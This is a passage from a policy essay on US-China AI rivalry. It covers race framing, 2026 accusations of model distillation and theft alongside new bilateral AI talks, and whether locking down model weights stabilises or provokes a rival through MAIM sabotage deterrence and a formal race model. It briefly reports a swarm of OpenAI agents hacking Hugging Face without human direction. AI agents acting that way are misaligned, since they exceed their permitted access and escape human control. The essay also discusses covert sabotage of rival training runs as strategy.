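American restrictions very probably made China try harder to build its own chips. China's interest in AI as a source of economic growth can be explained without American influence. There is little sign so far that race framing alone has changed Chinese goals, and efforts to secure model weights are too recent for their effects to show. If race framing has done damage, it has more likely done so by making Chinese officials suspicious of American proposals, as Xiao suggests in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that the two countries may lose one of their few remaining chances to cooperate if they see AI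 only as a rivalry.

### What "arms race" messages do to opinion

Experiments can separate words from actions, though only by measuring what ordinary people think. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known one as part of their 2019 survey of American attitudes, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They divided 2,000 Americans at random into four groups. One group read no article. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

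- the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official;
- an AI arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and how much that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

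On average, the respondents weakly agreed with both. The article about staying ahead of China had no significant effect on either answer. Only the warning with the Musk quotation had a significant effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, though it is unclear from the text what the percentage measures. The Hawking version of the same warning had no significant effect, which suggests that the Musk result depended on details of the wording or the speaker, or on luck.

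The experiment does not show that race framing is harmless, because all four groups, including the one that read no article, had first read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was starting. It therefore measured only what a nationalist article adds to that framing. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that between 12 and 15 per cent of each group gave no opinion on each statement, leaving roughly 430 answers per group. By the usual statistical rule, groups of that size will often miss an effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is not trivial in opinion research.

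The framing may also have reached most Americans already. In the 2019 survey, slightly more people rated Chinese AI research as above average than said the same of American research. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead as to say the United States was, and that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Yet Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that China might take the lead.

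An experiment in China came closer to comparing words with actions by having some people read about the competition between the two countries and others read about hostile American policies. Its registration, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021), planned for 2,400 respondents, with 250 to 300 in each group. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) found that reminders of AI competition or of American sanctions made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The paper attributes this effect, which was stronger among men and people with a college education, to nationalism. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) argues that the same national feeling can turn people against foreign AI and in favour of their own country's.

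Sharing data is one of the few ways citizens can help their country's AI companies, so this is a narrow route by which news of a race could speed up Chinese AI. The experiment measured only what people said they would share, and it reminded them of the competition, which is different from hearing an American official declare it. Sanctions and competition pushed them in the same direction, so the result gives little reason to blame one and excuse the other.

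Chinese and American publics may also react differently to news of a shifting balance of power. Schweinberger's (2022) parallel experiments on trade in the two countries support the idea that people in a declining power turn against economic cooperation more than people in a rising one. Neither public would be easy to persuade to support a joint AI agreement. In a multi-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa preferred international rules for AI to national ones, whereas Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. If Schweinberger's finding about trade carries over to AI, an American official who warns that China is catching up will harden opinion against cooperation mainly in the United States.

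## Theft accusations and AI talks in 2026

Public opinion matters most once a treaty needs votes, and in 2026 Washington and Beijing were still trying to start talks. They succeeded in the same months that American officials were accusing Chinese companies, more and more formally, of stealing American AI. If such accusations block cooperation, there should be evidence of it in 2026.

| 2026 | Accusations and restrictions | Talks |
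|---|---|---|
| 22–24 April | House committee backs the model-theft bill; White House issues NSTM-4; State Department sends Beijing a formal message | |
| 13–19 May | | Trump visits Beijing; China confirms that the two governments will hold AI talks |
| June | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos | |
| 8 September | Three agencies accuse six Chinese companies | |
| 20–26 September | | First AI dialogue; agreement on an incident channel |
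| 16–19 November | New limits on China's access to chips | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

### The April accusation and Beijing's reply

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, called extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Just Security explains that the bill would give officials 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that had attacked American models in this way, and that officials would publish a list. They would also have to find out how much the Chinese labs depend on distillation, which the public evidence has not settled.

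The next day Michael Kratsios signed a memorandum, known as NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Companies had made the complaint first. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security reports that the State Department told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* suggested that the accusation could complicate President Trump's trip to Beijing three weeks later.

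Within a day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. The embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies". In the same remarks, Guo asked the United States to do more to promote scientific exchange. Chinese diplomats often make this request, but he did not threaten the summit.

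The coming visit may have restrained the Americans more than the accusation troubled the Chinese. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told O'Brien that Trump might not want to upset Xi before the visit.

### A Chinese analysis of the memorandum

On 20 May, a research centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published a longer reply, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The researchers object to the word "theft", though they do not deny that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models. They see a double standard, because researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built two well-known models, Alpaca and Vicuna, with the help of text from OpenAI's GPT models. They add that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate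 libraries.

Their other example is that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers noticed. This example is weaker because Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, whereas the American companies forbid the distillation they complain about.

The researchers also expect that the crackdown would at first make Chinese developers pay more for the late stages of training and leave them short of good synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model. Later, it might force the large developers to innovate at a deeper level and push China towards its own computing power, data and models.

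This prediction that American measures will speed China up depends on Chinese labs losing access to American models. A lab whose proxy accounts stopped working would have the same reason to innovate if the American companies had cut it off without accusing it of theft.

Another observation in the analysis gives more support to critics of race framing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety. By April 2026, according to the analysis, which cites Bloomberg, three of these companies were using it to share information about Chinese distillation, which had never been part of its stated agenda. A Chinese official who hears Americans propose cooperation through a safety body now has a reason to doubt that safety is its only purpose.

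### Beijing in May and the order in June

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May as planned. AI was not a separate major item on the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which the same centre published on 25 May. But the two governments agreed to revive their AI dialogue, which had met once, in Geneva in 2024, and had stalled since Trump returned to office. Bessent then announced the plan to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

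The Fudan researchers thought Bessent's wording had moved the subject away from military rivalry and towards "a mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat". Five days earlier their colleagues had described NSTM-4 as the politicisation of a technical issue. This was the closest thing to a comparison of the two framings in 2026, and the shared-threat framing was received better. But Kratsios was threatening to punish Chinese companies and Bessent was offering to work with the Chinese government, so the researchers would probably have preferred Bessent's message in any wording.

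They also took his remarks about the American lead, and about building American values into the rules, as a bid to set the terms for everyone else. They wrote that a "binary logic" still governed the debate in Washington, which was about staying dominant and stopping China from catching up. In their view, the trade in advanced chips was the best available test of each side's sincerity, because anyone can check whether the chips arrive.

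*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by Stanford's DigiChina, says the summit followed six months in which both governments had been backing away from the confrontations of 2025. The United States had eased some chip controls, and China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026.

The June order restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable 5, whereas NSTM-4 had mostly stated intentions. The order applied to foreigners in general, so it singled out China less than Kratsios had. It did not affect Chinese organisations' access to Mythos, because they already had none. The plan for an AI dialogue remained in place after these events.

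### Twelve days in September

The accusation of 8 September was harsher than the one in April. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies also said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Kratsios had blamed entities based in China, but the agencies came close to blaming Beijing. China again called the charge groundless.

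Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was ready to discuss shared AI risks that weekend. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees Chinese economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York.

Bessent said after the talks that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in two months. He had also proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", which ranked the two countries even as it called for openness. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges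 as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and diplomats tend to use "candid" when they have disagreed.

Xi arrived in Washington that week for a state visit. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced that they would hold another round of the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

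The two governments described the dialogue differently. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Neither announcement addressed distillation or the May plan to keep models from non-state actors.

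### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he wanted the next round of talks to lead to the two sides exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and having a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips again on 16 November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

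Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a firmer result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that no "major" operation should begin without them. The first commitment is much broader, since an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major one. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement extends a November 2024 understanding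 between the two countries' presidents that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the official round of the dialogue took place in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the White House may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange it had promised. In a Caixin opinion article published five days after that meeting, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due in November. He called the incident channel a good first step but noted that it is used only after something has gone wrong.

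### Why the talks survived

The US and Chinese governments held talks in May and September 2026 despite accusations of theft. In September, He Lifeng met Bessent twelve days after American agencies came close to accusing the Chinese government of complicity. The events of 2026 do not fit the strong version of the case against race framing, which holds that hostile language makes cooperation impossible.

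The AI talks were hard to derail, though, because they were tied to the trade negotiations. Bessent and He are their countries' chief economic negotiators, and the September exchange on AI was part of a round of trade consultations. Their presidents had a tariff truce to extend, a dispute over rare earths to manage and a war around the Strait of Hormuz to worry about. China had little reason to give up a state visit over an advisory about proxy accounts. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the AI dialogue continued after the truce lapsed, that would be much stronger evidence that it can withstand hostility.

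Shared alarm about AI also helped. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and before the May summit Bessent was already talking about "a step change in the power of one large language model". In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without human direction. Lim and Kok report that calls for independent safety testing and common standards grew more urgent after such incidents. A government can want a channel for reporting AI incidents even if it distrusts the other side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only an admission that both are vulnerable.

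The accusations may therefore have done some damage that the alarm outweighed. One year is not enough to tell whether the governments would have started talking sooner, or gone further, if Kratsios and the agencies had kept quiet.

### Why they produced so little

A critic of race framing can still argue that hostile language empties talks of content, even if it doesn't prevent them. The talks certainly had little content. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, although Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the new stability last. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999,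 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Some explanations for why the talks produced little have nothing to do with the accusations. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time in September was very short, so the two sides had left the specifics for November. A source like this, speaking to a state-affiliated account, would be more likely to blame the schedule than to admit that the accusations had caused offense. But the Geneva meeting of 2024 had also achieved little, two years before NSTM-4. Early talks between rivals usually produce little, and those of 2026 were not noticeably less productive.

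George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, gives an explanation closer to the critics' own. He told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" mindset in Washington as the main problem, meaning the American hope of widening the gap. The Fudan researchers' "binary logic" is much the same complaint. Both complaints are about what the United States wants, and American rhetoric matters only as evidence of that. An American negotiator who spoke only of terrorists while his colleagues tightened the chip controls would not have answered either complaint.

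Racing did limit the talks, and not because of any Chinese reaction. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi asked for safeguards, but he had less to lose, since limits on the most advanced models would bind the leading country first, and Beijing objects to measures that might stop it from catching up. The case against race framing usually depends on how Beijing interprets American rhetoric, but Trump's belief that America must stay ahead would have constrained him even if he had never mentioned it in public.

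The accusations most plausibly affected which subjects the two governments discussed, and the governments were getting along partly by leaving out the alleged thefts. Chen thought that sensitive issues such as distillation and the military use of AI could wait until the two sides trusted each other more. The leaders discussed military AI within two months, but their announcements still left out distillation. Bessent also said that a spying scandal involving the chip company Nvidia had not come up in Shenzhen.

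Weight security could become a subject that negotiators discuss or one they avoid. Nearly all the accusations of 2026 concerned distillation, so they provide little direct evidence of how Beijing would respond to tighter security at American labs. But if Washington explains that security as protection against Chinese theft rather than against terrorists, it belongs with distillation among the subjects that negotiators avoid.

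Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to settle which incidents they must report through the incident channel, how quickly, and what follows if one of them stays silent. If criminals copied the weights of a leading American model, China would have as much reason as anyone to want a warning. If the White House had presented its labs' security as a defence against China, it might then have to tell Beijing that the defence had failed, possibly before it knew whether a Chinese agency was behind the theft.

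## Whether locking down labs reassures or alarms a rival

If the White House reported a stolen model, Beijing would at least learn something from the report. Effective security, by contrast, would leave Chinese analysts knowing less about American AI than they do now and Chinese companies with no chance of copying it. The security itself might therefore alarm Beijing, whether Washington said it was guarding against terrorists or against China.

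### Forts and shipyards

Robert Jervis asked whether a rival can tell a state's defensive measures from preparations for attack. If so, a peaceful state can buy only defenses, and its rival can judge its intentions from what it buys. A fort is a clear example of such a defense because it cannot be used to invade.

Like a fort, security around model weights cannot be used to attack anyone. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher with a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that most measures for protecting AI labs and data centres add little offensive power that could make a rival feel insecure. But a fort guards land that its owner already holds, while lab security guards a technology that is still improving. It keeps out thieves, but it can also let a government advance that technology unobserved.

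How much locking down labs alarms a rival depends on what the rival can see from outside. Sarah Kreps points out in her chapter that outsiders can't count AI progress the way they count missiles, because most of it is in datasets, proprietary code and private computer clusters. She considers uncertainty about a rival's abilities more dangerous than the abilities themselves, and would rather see AI advance quickly and visibly than slowly and in secret. Her argument assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of training even if companies keep their designs and data secret.

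Securing American labs also takes away one way for China to catch up. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach human-level AI first, expecting to put it to better use, and might concentrate on stealing the results. They would then have no reason to attack American labs. Good security would prevent the theft, and Beijing would have to spend more on its own models or try to slow the Americans down. Mueller offers this only as a possibility, and there is little public evidence that Beijing thinks this way.

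### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the prospect of rivals slowing each other down could create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, then head of Scale AI, had taken out the advertisement "America Must Win the AI War". They start from the claim that no great power would sit still while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system, and everyone would suffer if it lost control. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage such a project, and each would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the same treatment. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

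Suppose Chinese intelligence learned that an American company had set thousands of AI agents to design their own successors, with hardly any human involvement. Hendrycks has cited this kind of automated research as an example of a line that should trigger sabotage. China might first secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the computers in the data centre, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. The company would have a chance to stop the research at each step.

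According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM would be stable only if each state could see enough of the other's AI projects and had enough ability to sabotage them. Locking down a lab reduces both, because a spy who can read a lab's files can often tamper with them too.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) openly rely on the weakness of today's defences. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, they write, and security at most labs is "remarkably lax". They advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation, and warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. In a comment on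 *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, one of the proposal's authors called the theft of weights arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between states.

Leaving labs open to Chinese theft is hard to reconcile with the proposal's other aim of keeping powerful models from terrorists. Labs would have to keep out criminals and still let in Chinese intelligence, which means security of something like SL3 on RAND's scale and no higher. No American official could easily defend that policy in Congress. If China did steal a copy, Americans would also have to rely on Chinese security to keep it from anyone else.

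The worry about very strong security, which Katzke and Futerman share, is more serious. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that if leading AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could stop one only with missiles, and that deterrence based on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable. On this argument, the problem arises only near the top of RAND's security scale.

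### Whether the threats would work

The argument against strong locks is much weaker if deterrence by sabotage would fail anyway. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks it would fail because no rival could tell when a lab had crossed the line meant to trigger sabotage. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work will probably grow smoothly, with no moment at which an outsider could say the research had become automatic. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, in ways they do not foresee.

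Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

He also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers who discovered that someone had corrupted a training run could go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

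He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can monitor both without entering a lab, so securing model weights would do little to weaken this version of deterrence.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project might not deter the rival even if it were credible. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they reason that a government would lose about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it has little reason to halt. The RAND researchers also call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. They add that even if threats didn't stop a determined rival, they could still help by steering it away from the riskiest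 methods and making it spend money on protection.

That reply contains the plainest statement that securing labs can provoke a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project and dismissed demands for transparency and talks, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. In their account, hardening is proof only when combined with a refusal to talk, so a government that secured its labs while continuing to negotiate would not fit their description.

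Hendrycks recommends vulnerability, but later RAND work recommends resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want an American AI industry that can keep operating through attacks, so that nobody has much reason to launch them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In his chapter, Mueller worries most about small covert attacks, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden does not fear punishment, and a small attack can grow into a large war. Apparent weaknesses might invite such attacks. He concedes that a state cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

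Resilience does not require secrecy, though, since a company can build spare data centres in full view. Resilience may even conflict with weight security, because storing backup copies of a model in several places gives a thief more places to steal it from.

Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the conditions deterrence needs. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and the victim knows who did it, but an AI project has no equivalent moment. A state might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and outsiders may misjudge even a project they can see. An attack on an American data centre would also risk nuclear retaliation, which the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open as a response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on preempting a project rather than retaliating, so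 a saboteur does not need to be identifiable.

Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI, promises massive retaliation and deliberately makes it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced American work is. They call this risky but note that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". Beijing would have good reason to be alarmed, because the secrecy would be part of a bid to win.

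Securing model weights alone would reduce visibility less than supporters of MAIM might fear, because rivals can see little to begin with. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states watch chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations, even though DeepSeek publishes its weights. Arnold warns that a government might take a Chinese stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service as a dash to superintelligence and attack without cause, or it might miss a real breakthrough.

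### A race in which knowledge does harm

Most of these writers assume that rivals are safer when they can see each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build AI first. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

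How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Cutting safety slightly raises the chance of winning but also the chance that the winning AI fails, and at this level the two effects balance.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
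- If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, which is just enough haste to make chasing it pointless.

The table gives the chance of disaster their formulas produce for two teams when *μ* = 2, which means capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
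|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. When they know each other's capability, disaster is likely whenever they are close in capability, which happens more often. But knowing less can be riskier if enmity is low and capability matters little. With enmity (*e*) and the importance of capability (*μ*) both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know everyone's.

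Armstrong and his co-authors conclude from their model that teams should share more when enmity is low and capability counts for little, and keep their knowledge private when either is high. American and Chinese AI developers resemble the second case, so the advice seems to favour secrecy for them. But the co-authors add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and under the model's formulas that could easily cancel the benefit. At an enmity of 0.5, hiding capabilities lowers the risk from 23 to 19 per cent, but if the hiding raised enmity to 0.66, the risk would return to 23 per cent.

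In this example, enmity affects the risk more than information does. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 14 points to the risk when teams know only their own capability and 19 when they know everyone's. Revealing everyone's capability adds 4 points at the lower enmity and 8 or 9 at the higher. Race framing might therefore matter more than locking down labs. If Beijing became convinced that a successful American superintelligence would be as bad for China as a catastrophe, enmity (*e*) would be 1.

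The model leaves out theft, war and agreements, and its teams do not learn more as the race goes on. The conditions in its safest row also cannot be met, because companies now know a lot about their own AI systems, although they may still not know how hard superintelligence would be to build.

### Spies and thieves

The model and the sabotage theory disagree partly because they address different disasters. Armstrong and colleagues worry that a developer will hurry and lose control of an AI, and seeing that a rival is close makes developers hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja also worry that a government will attack in panic because it cannot tell how close its rival is to dominance, and a clear view of the rival's progress may prevent that.

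The effect of spying on these dangers depends on what the spy takes. A Chinese agent who reads a lab's internal test results tells Beijing how far ahead the lab is, which in the model moves the teams towards the bottom row of the table. An agent who copies the weights also shrinks the gap. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If theft cuts the lead to 0.2 and everyone knows it, the leader's risk rises to 80 per cent. Suspicion can be enough, because a company that suspects its rival has the weights will doubt that it has time to be careful. Amodei had this danger in mind when he described the American lead as time for safety.

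Theft may also prevent a war, because a government that expects to have a copy of a rival's model soon has little reason to bomb the lab that built it. Wildeford and Delaney use the possibility of theft to question whether superintelligence would bring domination. They thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, which would let it stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Rendall and colleagues cite others who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

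The reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that a reliably small gap would give states less reason to sabotage each other. But it adds that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability, so a thief who copied a model a few months old might still be far behind.

Theft probably makes accidents more likely and attacks less likely, at least until AI research becomes largely automatic. For now, accidents look like the nearer danger. Competition already hurries developers. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, noted in his 2025 chapter that outside testing of new models took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He allows that better testing methods explain some of the change. China would attack American data centres only if its leaders believed that permanent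 American domination was close, and there is little sign that they do. If they came to believe it, the balance of risk could shift towards attack, and a lab that Beijing could neither see into nor copy from would be more dangerous than it is today.

Spying is also a poor way to reassure anyone. AI Frontiers notes the fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to win the race, and a lab cannot let in spies who only monitor while keeping out those who steal. A state that expected sabotage would also be tempted to spread false reports understating its AI's abilities. Even accurate intelligence may mislead because AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Two governments could therefore examine the same model and disagree about who was ahead.

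### Guarding the files, publishing the results

A rival can learn what a model can do without having its weights. A company can lock up the files and still publish test results, a description of the model and how much computing power it used in training. Kreps has this kind of openness in mind, which requires neither publishing the code nor letting anyone inspect it. Different security measures therefore affect a rival's view differently.

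| Measure | Makes weights harder to copy | Hides progress |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data | Yes | Very little |
| Vetting and monitoring staff | Yes | Somewhat, because fewer people leak |
| Withholding test results | No | Yes |
| Concealing data centres | A little | Yes |

Peaceful and aggressive governments alike would want to keep model weights in isolated storage. Concealed data centres appeal much more to a government planning a surprise, and a peaceful government that built them would lose its neighbours' trust and the chance to verify an agreement. If Washington protected the weights and hid nothing else, Beijing could take that as some evidence of peaceful intent, as Jervis thought a rival could when a state bought forts and no tanks.

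Publishing results can reassure a rival only so much, because companies choose which results to release and outsiders often cannot test their strongest models. Checking the companies' claims would require inspections, which involve a tradeoff between transparency and security. Kreps also sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opened up alone could be at a disadvantage, and she thinks China might gamble on secrecy. At present, however, Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which gives Americans more information than any test report.

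In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, publishing results would itself add a few points of risk, but American companies already publish theirs because customers compare AI models before buying. Exaggeration may be the larger problem. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of human-level AI when its rival is nervous, but he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it and that governments have a relatively small voice.

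Publishing results also doesn't restore a rival's chance to copy the model. A Chinese planner who reads that an American model can do most of the work of an AI researcher, and knows that nobody in China can steal it, has less to guess about but may be more frightened. He will want to know what the Americans intend to do with their lead. Mueller expects a rival to believe actions over words when the two conflict, so a reassuring promise from Washington might not convince him. He would find a speech about beating China easier to believe, because it would match the American chip controls.

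## What the nuclear record shows

American officials have guarded nuclear secrets since the 1940s, sometimes to stay ahead of a rival and sometimes to keep bombs away from terrorists. Their record offers some evidence on whether the stated reason matters. The evidence is imperfect because other things usually changed when the reason did, and because the fullest accounts of cooperation with China come from Americans who took part in it.

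### The first monopoly

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the American bomb project sent the Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than "a few years", because physicists abroad already knew the basic facts. They also argued that having more bombs than anyone else would not make the country safe, because a rival that feared losing an arms race might strike first, particularly if it suspected the Americans of aggressive intentions.

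The Franck Report said that every country would want to prevent nuclear war and that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement, which is the structure of a trust game. If the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, the report argued, other countries would find it hard to believe that a government that had secretly built such a weapon wanted to abolish it. It suggested first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

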